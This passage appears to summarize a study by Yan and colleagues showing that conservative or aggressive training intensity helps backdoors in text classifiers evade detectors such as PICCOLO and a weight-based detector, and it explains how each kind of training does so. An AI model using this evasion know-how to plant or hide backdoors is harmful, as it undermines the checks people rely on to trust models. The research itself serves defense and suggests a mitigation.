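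Changing the training intensity cut the weight-based detector's detection rate from 100% to 0% on the hate-speech data. Aggressive and conservative training both made backdoors harder to detect in 12 of the 18 combinations of dataset, trigger and detector. That count may understate the effect, because PICCOLO already caught almost none of the moderately trained film-review models, so its detection rate could hardly fall further.

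Conservative and aggressive training evade detection in different ways. After conservative training, a search can still reach the trigger, but the loss there is high (about 5.0 in one example, compared with 0.6 after moderate training), so the detector may find the right trigger and reject it. After aggressive training, the network responds to the exact trigger but hardly at all to similar ones, so the search has no gradient to follow. Aggressive training also moves the weights much further from where they started, outside the range covered by the weight-based detector's training data.

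In this study, the attacker trains the model and can deliberately choose settings such as the learning rate and training length. An attacker who only poisons data can't choose them, but developers vary them for their own reasons. Yan and colleagues suggest training weight-based detectors on models from a wider range of training intensities, though they didn't test this.
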